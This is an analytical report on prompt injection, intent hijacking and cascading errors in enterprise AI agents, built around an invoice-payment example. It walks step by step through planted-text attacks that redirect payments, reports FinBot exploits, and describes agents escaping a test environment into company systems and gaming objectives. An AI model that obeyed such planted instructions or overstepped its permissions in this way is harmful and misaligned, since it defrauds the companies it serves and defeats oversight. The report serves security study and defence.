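# Intent hijacking and cascading hallucinations in enterprise AI agents, and their effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability

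## Enterprise agents and the three security properties

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model plans steps towards it, calls tools such as a mailbox or a database, reads the results and continues. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort correspondence and process invoices. This work requires standing permission to read company data and usually to change it, so an agent's errors can do more damage than a chatbot's. A chatbot's error has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may act on its own error, for example by making a payment, before anyone sees it.

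In intent hijacking, an attacker changes an agent's goal, plan or choice of task. In a cascading hallucination, a model produces a false statement, which is then treated as fact and built on in later steps, in stored memory or by other agents. Either can expose data, corrupt records or halt work. Information security has long classified such harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability.

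### The agent loop

Suppose a company buys parts from several hundred suppliers and uses two agents to handle its bills. The invoice agent reads supplier emails, matches invoices to purchase orders (the company's records of what it ordered and at what price) and updates the supplier records. The payment agent uses those records to pay suppliers.

An email arrives with an invoice for $18,400. The software around the invoice agent assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the goal, the text of the email and a description of each tool the model may use. The model responds with a short plan and a request to call one tool, such as a search for purchase order 4471. The model can only produce text, so the software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model then uses the longer prompt to choose its next step, such as comparing the amounts,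 marking the invoice as matched or stopping. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an agent by this cycle of prompting a model, acting on its output and returning the result in the next prompt.

Each result therefore informs the next decision. If the search returns the wrong order, or the model misreads the amount, the mistake stays in the prompt for the rest of the task and looks like the correct entries.

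Agents differ in how much the model decides. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, describes a range from hard-coded workflows to systems in which the model's reasoning determines every step. An agent at the hard-coded end does little planning that an attacker could change.

Most enterprise agents have some form of memory. Short-term memory holds the steps taken, tools called and information found in the current session. Long-term memory persists between sessions, usually in storage outside the model. The invoice agent might save a note that one supplier bills freight separately and use it again next month, but a false note would last just as long.

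Agents also draw on company documents through retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a document store for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use the firm's current payment policy, for example, rather than what it learned in training. The prompt then contains text that neither the developer nor the user wrote for this task, and possibly text that nobody has checked.

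In larger systems, an orchestrating agent splits a task into parts, assigns each part to a specialised agent and assembles the results. In OWASP's example from software operations, one agent plans deployments, another monitors performance and a third reverses changes that go wrong. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's agent project, describes a progression from chatbots with little integration, to single agents with memory and tools, to a central agent that manages others. Standard protocols now cover the connections, with the Model Context Protocol linking an agent to its tools and Agent2Agent linking agents to one another. These links often carry conclusions in plain language without the evidence that led to them.

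### What the two agents can read and change

The invoice company has no orchestrating agent. Its two agents meet only in the shared records, under the following permissions.

| | Invoice agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | The accounts mailbox, including attachments from any sender; purchase orders; supplier records; payment policy; its own notes from earlier invoices | Supplier records, including bank details; the list of matched invoices; past payments |
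| Can change | Supplier records, including bank details; the status of an invoice; its own notes; outgoing replies to suppliers | Payment instructions to the bank; the ledger entry that marks an invoice as paid |
| Cannot do | Move money; alter a purchase order | Read email; alter a supplier record |

Each agent logs in under its own service account, and payments below a limit set by the company need no human approval. The agent exposed to outsiders cannot make payments, and the payment agent cannot receive mail. This resembles the separation of duties an auditor would ask for, but it is weaker because the payment agent accepts the bank details in the supplier record without checking them. Anyone who can influence the invoice agent's edits to that record can therefore influence where the money goes.

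The company is invented, but OWASP describes similar scenarios. In one, an attacker uses hidden instructions to make an office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and an employee who trusts the assistant wires the money. In another, instructions inside a submitted document lead an agent that processes expense claims to approve high-value transactions without verification. Both are threat-modelling exercises, not reports of incidents. In the first, an employee still has to send the payment, whereas the invoice company's smaller payments go out without human involvement.

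### Hallucination and prompt injection

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The invoice agent hallucinates if it reports that purchase order 4471 covers the invoice when no such order exists. This can happen without an attacker, and the false statement may be as fluent and specific as a true one.

Prompt injection, by contrast, is an attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, an employee might tell the invoice agent to ignore its matching rules.

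In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, without interacting with the system directly. The victim is often the person who relies on the agent. The invoice agent is far more exposed to this than to direct injection, because few people use it but many send it email, and anyone who learns the mailbox address can do so.

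Both forms of injection exploit the way language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to this shared channel. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a web form passes text to a database, which executes part of it as a command. The invoice agent's model receives its system prompt and a stranger's email as one run of text and has to infer which parts carry authority.

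### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The usual definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability come from US federal law. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) takes them from a 2002 statute and defines the loss of each property. NIST wrote the standard for federal agencies, but its vocabulary has spread and lasted. According to NIST's glossary entry for *security objective*, later publications such as SP 800-53, the institute's catalogue of security controls, still take the term from FIPS 199.

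A loss of confidentiality is "the unauthorized disclosure of information". If the invoice agent's reply to one supplier quotes a competing supplier's prices, the company has lost confidentiality, whether an attacker caused the disclosure or the agent made a mistake.

Integrity means protecting information from improper modification or destruction, and the statutory definition also includes authenticity and non-repudiation (a party cannot later deny having taken an action). For the accounts department, integrity means that the records are right and the payments go to the right people in the right amounts. The older definition concerns information, so it needs a slight extension to cover an agent's actions, such as payments, which can be wrong even when every record behind them is accurate.

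Availability fails when something disrupts access to, or use of, information or a system. The practical test is whether work can continue. An invoice agent that gets stuck re-reading the same attachment harms availability even if no data leaks or changes.

Deletion can compromise both integrity and availability. FIPS 199 counts the destruction of information as a loss of integrity, so erasing a supplier file is immediately an integrity failure. It also becomes an availability failure when the payment agent needs the file and cannot find it.

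The standard also supplies a simple notation for how much each loss would matter. An organisation rates the potential impact as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic), separately for each property. For the suppliers' bank details, the invoice company might write:

SC(bank details) = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

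where SC stands for security category. The ratings are illustrative, but the gap between the first two is realistic. Suppliers print their bank details on every invoice they send, so disclosure does limited harm, while one altered account number can send a large payment to a thief. A company that thinks of AI security mainly as preventing leaks would protect this data against the lesser danger.

To rate a whole system, NIST takes the highest impact found among its types of information, property by property:

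impact(system, *p*) = max over information types *t* of impact(*t*, *p*)

If a system that holds bank details also holds negotiated prices, which need moderate confidentiality, its overall confidentiality rating rises to moderate and its integrity rating stays high. NIST gives the example of a power plant whose sensor readings need no confidentiality but high integrity and availability.

For simplicity, this method leaves out running programs, a limitation that matters for agents. According to a footnote in the standard, programs also need protection, but the ratings of the information are assumed to give an adequate worst case. That assumption was reasonable for a database, but it is much less safe for the payment agent, because the possible loss depends on how much money the agent may send as well as on the sensitivity of what it stores.

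### How NIST classifies the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy sorts indirect prompt injection attacks by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy. It uses "privacy" where FIPS 199 uses "confidentiality", and applies the term to unauthorised access to any restricted or proprietary information, including business secrets.

Attacks on availability include instructions that give the model a time-consuming task before it answers or forbid it to use a particular tool. A subtler attack makes the model replace characters with near-identical ones, so that a later call to another program fails. If a hostile email made an invoice agent do this to the order numbers it copies, the agent's searches would return nothing and unmatched invoices would pile up.

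Integrity attacks can produce false summaries, suppress sources, poison document stores or hijack an agent to perform an attacker's task. They also include injections that spread themselves by making an email assistant send copies to everyone in the contact list. Privacy attacks make a model pass on what it can read, for example by forwarding emails to the attacker's inbox or by requesting a web address that contains the stolen data.

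The categories overlap, and "integrity" in particular has two definitions. Under FIPS 199 (2004), integrity is lost when information is improperly changed. Vassilev and colleagues (2025) say it is lost when an attacker makes the system work against its intended objectives. If an injected instruction makes the invoice agent send a price list to an outsider, every record in the company may still be correct. The company has then lost only confidentiality under FIPS 199, but the agent's integrity has also failed under the 2025 definition. The FIPS 199 definition is more useful for describing damage to a business because it separates the hijacking from its effects.

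Much of the taxonomy's evidence on indirect injection comes from researchers' demonstrations, many of them against chatbots and email assistants. These demonstrations show that each kind of harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described security research focused on agents as still in its early stages. The taxonomy also excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. It therefore does not cover an invoice agent that invents a purchase order without any attack, although the resulting wrong payment is an integrity loss under FIPS 199.

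### Where the names come from

The terms for these failures in agents are recent. OWASP's agent project published its first guide, a list of agentic threats, in February 2025. Version 1.1 of the list, from December 2025, numbers the threats T1 to T17. Cascading hallucination attacks are T5, and intent hijacking, which the project calls "intent breaking and goal manipulation", is T6.

OWASP (2025) also released a shorter ranking, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025, with its own numbering. ASI01, agent goal hijack, corresponds closely to T6. ASI08, cascading failures, is broader than T5 because it covers any fault that spreads between agents, not only false statements.

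Both lists are separate from OWASP's older Top 10 for language-model applications. The threat list refers to entries in that Top 10 by their 2025 numbers, some of which became outdated when OWASP (2026) issued a new edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed first, while excessive agency, the risk from systems with more power to act than their task requires, rose from sixth to third.

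Forrester, a research and advisory firm, uses similar terms in its guidance for corporate managers. Knowles (2025), in *Forrester launches AEGIS to help CISOs secure agentic AI systems*, reported the launch of the AEGIS framework (Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails for Information Security) on 22 August 2025 and listed goal hijacking and cascading system failures among the risks it addresses. In *Introducing AEGIS*, Forrester divides the framework into six domains, from governance and identity management to network architecture, and urges security chiefs to secure "intent, not just infrastructure". Forrester's later *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security* makes intent a separate security domain.

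These frameworks record what practitioners consider important, not how often each risk occurs. In the announcement *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, for example, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario insist that the ten risks "are not theoretical". They name a case of agent goal hijack, EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made an office assistant leak data, but they name no case of cascading failures.

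## How an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do

OWASP has defined intent hijacking twice. Its threat list describes T6, intent breaking and goal manipulation, as an attack on an agent's planning and goal-setting that lets the attacker redirect the agent's objectives and reasoning. OWASP defines ASI01, agent goal hijack, more specifically as the manipulation of an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways", as quoted in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on OWASP's review board. The methods listed in the definition include prompts, deceptive tool outputs, messages between agents and poisoned external data.

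Both definitions concern what the agent is trying to do. OWASP has separate entries, T2 and ASI02, for tool misuse, which is what the agent then does with its tools. If a planted message makes the invoice agent try to change a supplier's bank account, the new aim is the hijack and the resulting database update is the tool misuse. One incident can therefore have several OWASP labels, so adding up the incidents under each label will count some of them more than once.

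### Instructions and data in one stream of text

OWASP attributes T6 to the lack of separation between data and instructions, which Vassilev and colleagues also identified as the weakness behind prompt injection. OWASP considers goal manipulation a larger problem than prompt injection because an injected objective can shift an agent's reasoning over a long period.

Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of the instruction packages ("skills") that users install to teach agents new tasks, explains why this remedy does not work for agents. Conventional injection exploits a program's failure to keep code and data apart, but skills have no such separation to begin with. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the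 model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers are also text, and the model may not follow the instruction.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, is more optimistic. It classifies indirect prompt injection as control-flow hijacking, an old kind of attack in which outside input decides what a program does next, and argues that agents lack protections that operating systems have had for decades. On this view, defending against the attack requires adding those protections to agents but no new theory.

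The analogy is useful, but it understates how hard it is for an agent to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. An operating system can usually distinguish a program from a document. A supplier's email, however, often contains legitimate requests, such as a correction to a delivery address, and an invoice agent that ignored every request from outside would be of little use. Scale AI's *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* reports the same problem in agents that stop to ask for clarification. Filters helped, but the answer an agent needs and the instruction it should ignore often arrive in the same message, so removing the instruction can damage the answer.

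### A hijack from email to payment

Suppose an attacker wants the money due to a real supplier. The attacker can plant a sentence that leads the invoice company's two agents to send the payment to the attacker instead.

1. The invoice agent reads the planted text. An email arrives from an address that resembles the supplier's, with an invoice for $18,400 attached. The attachment also contains a paragraph in white type on a white background. It reads like a processing notice, directs whoever handles the invoice to update the supplier's bank details first, and gives a new account number. An employee would see an ordinary invoice, but the software extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and adds it to the prompt.

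2. The model treats the text as part of the task. The paragraph uses the language of an accounts department and concerns a job that the agent really does. The model has to judge from wording and position whether it carries the company's authority, and in this case it judges wrongly.

3. The instruction becomes a sub-goal. The model writes a plan: update the supplier record, find purchase order 4471, compare the amounts, mark the invoice as matched. The software includes this plan in the next prompt. The attacker's demand now appears in the agent's own words beside three legitimate steps, with no sign that it came from the attachment.

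4. The agent carries out the sub-goal with its own permissions. The model requests the update and the software runs it under the invoice agent's service account. The database accepts the change because that account may edit bank details.

5. The agent reports normal work. Its summary states that it updated the supplier record and matched the invoice to the order. Both statements are true, and an employee who reads only the summary has no reason to open the attachment.

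The payment agent then finds a matched invoice and sends the money to the account on file, without review if the amount is below the company's limit. The payment agent still has the goal and plan that the company gave it, so the attacker has not hijacked it, but it is working from a corrupted record.

The attack can fail at any step. The model may recognise the paragraph as suspicious, or a rule in the software may block the update. Success rates differ widely between systems. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a paper on multi-step injection attacks, assumes that the attacker can run similar tasks on a comparable agent beforehand and revise the planted text until it works. This assumption is reasonable for any company that uses a widely sold product, since an attacker can buy the same one.

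### Changing the goal, the plan or the facts

In the trace, the attacker added a step to the invoice agent's plan, but the agent's goal was still to process an invoice. An attacker can also remove a step from the plan, such as the comparison with the purchase order, or reorder the steps.

An attacker can go further and change the agent's goal. The planted text might lead the invoice agent to abandon the invoice, collect the prices that other suppliers charge, and send them out in a reply. These actions no longer serve the original task, so the attack should be easier to notice for anyone who compares them with the assignment. An attacker can also alter a goal without replacing it. Most agents have several objectives, such as accuracy and speed, and the attacker may only need to make one outweigh the others.

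An attacker can also falsify the facts an agent relies on, without changing its goal or plan. Suppose the company's procedure tells the invoice agent to compare the account number on each invoice with the supplier record, and to update the record when they differ. A forged invoice with a different account number is then enough, and it contains no instruction for a filter to detect. The agent updates the record and pays the attacker while following the company's procedure exactly.

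A broad reading of the definition of intent hijacking would cover the forged invoice, because ASI01 includes poisoned external data among the attacker's methods. On a narrower reading, hijacking means a change to the agent's goal, plan or choice of task. The forged invoice deceives the agent but changes none of these, since the agent is still trying to do what the company asked, in the way the company asked. Once the payment agent relies on the altered record, the invoice also starts a seeded cascade, which is a chain of errors that begins from a falsehood an attacker planted. If an employee had corrected the record first, there would have been a false entry but no cascade.

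Some false information changes the agent's plan. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) defines data injection as planting malicious data that does not explicitly tell the agent to perform a task, and distinguishes two effects. In one, the data passes into a tool's inputs or the final answer, as when an agent copies a false news item from a web search into an email. In the other, the agent treats the data as a prompt that determines its next action. The paper's example is a user who asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. An attacker who wrote the guide controls the agent's next steps because the agent treats the guide as instructions while trying to help the user.

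An attack can be classified as hijacking the agent's plan when the attacker's text supplies the steps, even if no sentence in it is addressed to the agent. If the attacker supplies only a value, such as an account number, for a step in the company's own procedure, the plan is intact and the attack is a planted falsehood.

Cases near the line can be hard to classify. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that gives coding agents a false fact about who wrote a comment. The attacker posts the comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and forges its origin details so that the agent attributes it to the project's maintainer. The agent then runs the command in the comment as if it were the maintainer's fix. The agent is still trying to solve the user's problem and may even be obeying a rule to trust only maintainers.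 This falls on the hijacking side of the line because the attacker chose the command. Yet inspecting the comment's wording might reveal nothing wrong, since a real maintainer could have written something similar.

The distinction is also harder to apply in an investigation than to define. In ordinary software, the program code determines where each piece of data goes, so security tools can follow an untrusted value from entry to use. *Prompt Flow Integrity* points out that in a language model, every input can influence the output to some extent. An investigator with the whole prompt may still be unable to tell which sentence produced a given step.

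### OWASP's five forms

OWASP illustrates T6 with five scenarios. In one of them, direct plan injection, the attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its original instructions and combine its tools to do something unauthorised, such as sending out data.

In indirect plan injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a tool's output, and the agent mistakes them for part of its goal. The white paragraph in the invoice is an example, because the agent receives the invoice through its mailbox tool.

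Gradual plan injection spreads the change over several small sub-goals that each look reasonable. An attacker posing as a supplier might first ask the invoice agent to record freight separately, which is common practice. In a later message, the attacker explains that freight charges do not need a purchase order. If the agent saves both points in its notes, the attacker can eventually send invoices for freight that nobody ordered. No single message contains a request for a fraudulent payment, so checking each message in isolation could miss the attack.

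*Blocking at the Boundary* defines multi-step attacks more strictly, requiring at least two causally connected stages that each contribute materially to the result. Splitting one instruction across several messages does not qualify, which prevents researchers from presenting a simple attack as a sophisticated one. The freight example meets this standard if the invoices succeed only because of the earlier notes.

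In a reflection loop trap, an attacker provokes the agent into endless or excessively deep self-analysis. This harms availability because it uses up resources and prevents the agent from reaching a decision. OWASP treats the attack as goal manipulation because it targets the agent's reasoning about its own plan, although the goal the company set may stay the same.

In the last form, which OWASP calls meta-learning vulnerability injection, an attacker corrupts what an agent learns from past results. Only agents that adjust their behaviour with experience are open to this attack. For example, the invoice company might let its agent review each month's rejected invoices and loosen any matching rule that employees often overrule. An attacker could submit many invoices with small, harmless mismatches that busy employees would approve. The agent would learn to tolerate larger discrepancies, and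 would continue to do so after the attacker's invoices were no longer in its prompt.

These forms overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Direct" and "indirect" refer to the route, "gradual" to the pace, the loop trap to the effect, and the corruption of learning to where the change persists. The freight attack, for example, is both indirect and gradual. The list gives design reviewers useful prompts, but it would be a poor way to classify attacks in order to count them.

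### Where the planted text gets in

An agent's prompt has many sources besides the email and web pages where researchers often begin their attacks. *Blocking at the Boundary* lists six places where an attacker can put content: skills, tool descriptions, observations (the results the agent receives as it works), memory, existing files and files that the attacker creates. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can place text but cannot act on the company's systems. Every consequential effect has to come from an action that the agent or one of its sub-agents proposes.

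For an enterprise agent, the main entry points differ in who can write to them and when the agent reads what they wrote.

| Entry point | Who can plant text there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | When it handles the message |
| Company documents | Employees, and outsiders whose files the company stores | When a search retrieves the passage |
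| Web pages | The owner of the page, or anyone who can post a comment on it | When it visits the page |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, or anyone who breaks into the supplier's server | Whenever the software offers it the tool |
| Skills | The author, or the owner of any outside source that the skill refers to | The short description at the start, the rest on use |
| Memory | Anyone whose text leads the agent to save a note | In later tasks that use the note |
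| Other agents | Anyone who controls or has hijacked the sending agent | When the message or shared record arrives |

Tool descriptions deserve more attention than they usually get. A company may scan every incoming email and still give its agent a tool description that an outside supplier can rewrite at any time. The agent needs the description to use the tool, so it reads that text before it handles any customer request or invoice.

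Skills raise the same problem at a larger scale. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt before the user asks for anything, even if the agent never uses the skill. The paper cites a demonstration in which three lines of plain formatted text redirected an agent. It also cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, which found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, refer to untrusted outside sources for instructions. Those skills account for 6.7 million installations. These figures measure exposure, since a reference to an outside source is not malicious in itself. However, whoever controls the source can change what the agent reads after the company has approved the skill.

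If an agent has memory, an attack can take effect long after it is made. The invoice agent could save a false note in March and act on it in June, when the email that caused it is no longer in the prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* compares memory poisoning to tampering with a data store that doesn't record where its contents came from. Like an email, a poisoned note can either hijack the agent's plan or only supply a false fact, depending on its content.

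Messages between agents carry authority that an outside email lacks. If an orchestrating agent accepts a hijacked agent's output as a finding, the attacker's sub-goal can enter a part of the system that outsiders cannot reach. *Ring-0 by Default* describes this as the same hijack spreading through messages whose sender labels are only text.

### FinBot and the goal of speed

FinBot is a capture-the-flag exercise that OWASP built around an invoice system for practicing these attacks. Players earn points by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes an early version that focused on goal manipulation in a simulated financial-services company.

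That version gave an attacker two ways in. Open Agent AI Security's *finbot analysis*, a review of the demonstration's code, found an administrative page that let anyone set goals for the agent without logging in. The software copied those goals word for word into the system prompt as an explicit override. It also added the supplier's uncleaned description of each invoice to the prompt. The agent could mark invoices as paid, and the system kept no audit log. *SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit 2026* (2026), a lab guide for FinBot players, starts with the invoice description, which players use to make the agent reveal its approval rules, including its financial thresholds and policy on urgent invoices. An attacker would want to know these rules before trying to get round them.

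The current version of FinBot is closer to a real business. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes several agents that register suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages. Malicious supplier data can flow up into administrative work and across to other customers of the platform through shared context. Players can also tamper with tool descriptions. Sessionize's *Perfectly Compliant, Completely Compromised*, the abstract of a conference session based on FinBot, describes an attack in which someone rewrites a tool's description. The agent, still following its instructions, then approves a supplier, sends a status email, makes a payment and leaks customers' personal data in a single turn.

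An attacker does not always need to give an agent a new goal. In *Agentic Threats*, Howe (2025) presented an insecure invoice agent inspired by FinBot, which she helped to lead, according to OWASP's *Meet FinBot*. The agent had a $20,000 approval limit and an objective to process invoices quickly. Howe submitted an invoice $1,000 over the limit, and the agent correctly refused it. It refused again when she argued. She then asked how it made its decisions, learned about the speed objective, and stressed that the invoice was urgent, after which the agent approved it.

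Howe exploited an objective the developer had written. She first had to discover it, and then she made it outweigh the spending limit. She classifies the attack as T6 and also as a leak of the system prompt. She calls the prompt-injection label "a bit of a stretch", presumably because her messages looked more like an impatient supplier's than like an override.

The agent then refused an invoice $1,500 over the limit, but approved it when she reminded the agent of the one it had just accepted. Howe presents this as memory poisoning, but the reminder was true. The mistaken approval had become a precedent, and each further approval would add another.

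These are single demonstrations against a deliberately vulnerable system, so they show how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. They also reveal a design error that careful companies could make. The spending limit was an instruction to the model, so other instructions could outweigh it. If ordinary program code had rejected every invoice above $20,000, the invoice would have failed regardless of how the supplier's urgency affected the model.

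### The confused deputy

Unlike the agent in Howe's demonstration, which broke a rule, the invoice agent in the bank-details trace broke no access rules. This is why ordinary security software has trouble with hijacked agents.

An access-control system decides whether a particular account may perform a particular operation on a particular object. For the crucial step in the trace, the check looks like this:

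permit(invoice agent, update, supplier's bank details) = yes

The answer is correct, because the company wants its agent to keep supplier records up to date. But the check gives the same answer whether the update began with a genuine change of bank or with the white paragraph in the attachment, because it does not test where the request came from or what it is for.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they lack themselves. OWASP gives the example of a user who tricks an agent with higher privileges into running a database query that the user could not run alone. OWASP recommends checking whether the person who submitted the prompt has permission for the action. This check works against an employee who types an improper request, but it does not help with the hostile invoice, because the attacker never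 logs in and the agent is carrying out the company's own task.

*Ring-0 by Default* uses a definition that fits the invoice case better, in which untrusted input induces a process to use the authority it holds for its user. The paper notes that computer scientists invented capabilities to solve this problem. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants specific rights over it, so a request must carry its own authority. With capabilities, a supplier's email could carry the right to submit an invoice but not the right to change a bank account, and the invoice agent's general permission to edit records would no longer be enough to make that change.

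Reducing an agent's permissions also helps, but only up to a point. The invoice company already prevents its invoice agent from moving money. But the agent can still edit bank details, which is the permission the attacker needs. That permission is not obviously excessive, since some person or program has to enter the details.

Human approval can also fail because the reviewer sees the same false justification that misled the agent. The coding agents in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* asked the user to confirm every command by default. But when explaining their reasoning, they presented the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix, and the paper concludes that a user would probably approve it. Approval protects more when the reviewer has an independent source, such as a supplier's phone number that the company recorded before the email arrived.

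### Intent, and the need for an attacker

Forrester draws a broader lesson from the blindness of access controls. It argues that security teams need to examine purpose as well as actions, and Forrester defines agentic intent as the relationship between an agent's assigned objective, its constraints and the path of action it selects over time. A prompt is therefore not the same thing as intent. Forrester divides intent into five layers, which fit the invoice agent as follows:

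- Maker intent is what the developer designed the agent to do, here to read and match invoices.
- Organisational intent is the company's reason for using it, such as paying suppliers correctly with less clerical work.
- Role intent covers what a person in a given job may ask of it. A clerk may request a correction to a supplier record.
- User intent is what that person wants now, perhaps to clear today's mailbox.
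- Agent intent is the course of action that the agent selects.

In the bank-details attack, only the agent's intent differs from the other layers. If a dishonest clerk had typed the instruction, the user's intent would have differed too, and a limit on what the clerk's role may request should have stopped it. The layers help an investigator look for where a failure began. However, several of them exist mainly in people's heads, and a monitoring tool can check an agent against them only if the company has written them down.

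Forrester's definition of intent does not mention an attacker, so it is wider than OWASP's T6, which begins with attackers who exploit the agent. An agent can violate policy while completing its task with no outside interference, though Forrester would not necessarily call every such violation intent hijacking. Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* lists "intent hijacking" and "behaviors that achieve objectives" as separate risks. It does not define intent hijacking, but its discussion of the security of intent warns of attackers who manipulate an agent's objectives through prompt injection, poisoned data or subtle framing. Forrester therefore appears to use the term in a sense close to OWASP's and to put failures that involve no attacker under another heading.

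OWASP separates attacks on an agent's goals from misalignment less clearly than its definition of T6 suggests. It has a separate entry, T7, for misaligned and deceptive behaviour, summarised as arising "without direct malicious input", but the longer description in the same guide includes attackers who use prompt injection. The Top 10 is similarly unclear about ASI10, rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce these as agents that show misalignment and self-directed action, while the definition in Resilient Cyber refers to "malicious or compromised" agents. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* lists goal drift and reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the intended work) among the causes of ASI10, neither of which requires an attacker.

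The term "hijacking" is clearer if it is reserved for cases with an attacker, and "goal misreading" is used when an agent pursues something its operator did not want and no attacker is involved. Forrester describes a hypothetical research agent that optimises the use of cloud computers and disrupts critical work by reassigning processing capacity without approval. At the invoice company, an agent with a target for clearing its backlog might mark doubtful invoices as matched. Similarly, an agent whose objective was speed could approve an over-limit invoice before any supplier had complained.

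In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were pursuing a benchmark objective when they escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forrester interprets the incident as an attempt to meet that objective, with no separate intent to hack a company, which makes it a case of goal misreading.

A hijack and a misreading require different responses. After a hijack, a company has to find the planted text, look for other agents that read it and assume that the attacker will try again. After a misreading, it has to change the objective or the constraints, and searching for an intruder would waste time. Forrester expects security chiefs to have to choose between starting an incident response and filing a request to correct the agent's behaviour. The database log may be identical in both cases, with a permitted account making a permitted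 change. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the text the agent read before it adopted the sub-goal, so a company that records only its agents' actions may be unable to tell which failure occurred.

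## How often hijacking succeeds

Researchers measure hijacking by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for recent models range from 0% to 92%. Much of this variation comes from differences between tests. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 0.5% by one measure and 63% by another.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a simulated workplace for testing agents, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, which researchers still use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four settings: an office suite, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging app Slack. Each test case pairs a harmless task from the user with a harmful one from an attacker. The user might ask for a summary of unread emails while the attacker tries to make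 the agent send the calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where untrusted text normally would, such as in the body of an email.

After the run, a program checks the simulated workplace to see whether the money moved or the email went out, which is more reliable than asking another language model to judge what happened. The test also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, because failing to make a bank transfer for an attacker is no evidence of security if the agent cannot make one for its own user.

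*AgentDojo* acknowledged that its first attacks were relatively simple. A low success rate for a fixed collection of attacks may only mean that developers have prepared for those attacks. Real attackers can be adaptive, meaning that they rewrite the attack text when it fails.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in adaptive attackers by paying people to break the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations. The average success rates, in per cent, were much higher for indirect injection than for direct:

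| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
| Prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Conflicting objectives | 7.0 | – | 7.0 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 |

The gap is widest for prohibited actions, which is a concern for an agent that reads strangers' invoices and can edit records. The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts amount to about 3.4%, well below the 12.7% average. The two figures evidently use different counts, so the 27.1% is not the chance that any one hostile message will work. When the researchers ran a selected set of attacks repeatedly, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

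Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems, later ran a competition on indirect injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the participant filled in one part of the outside content, such as the text of an email.

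Participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters they ran around their models. But participants could plant text only once per attempt, and the agent had only one turn to act on it.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model graded the agent's final reply as hiding it from the user. Participants made 8,648 successful attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

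These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they also require concealment. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met it in about 24% of cases, so its rate of harmful action was probably near 2%, four times its reported rate. If an agent pays a thief, the company has lost the money even if the agent's summary mentions the new account number, although the mention may help the company react sooner.

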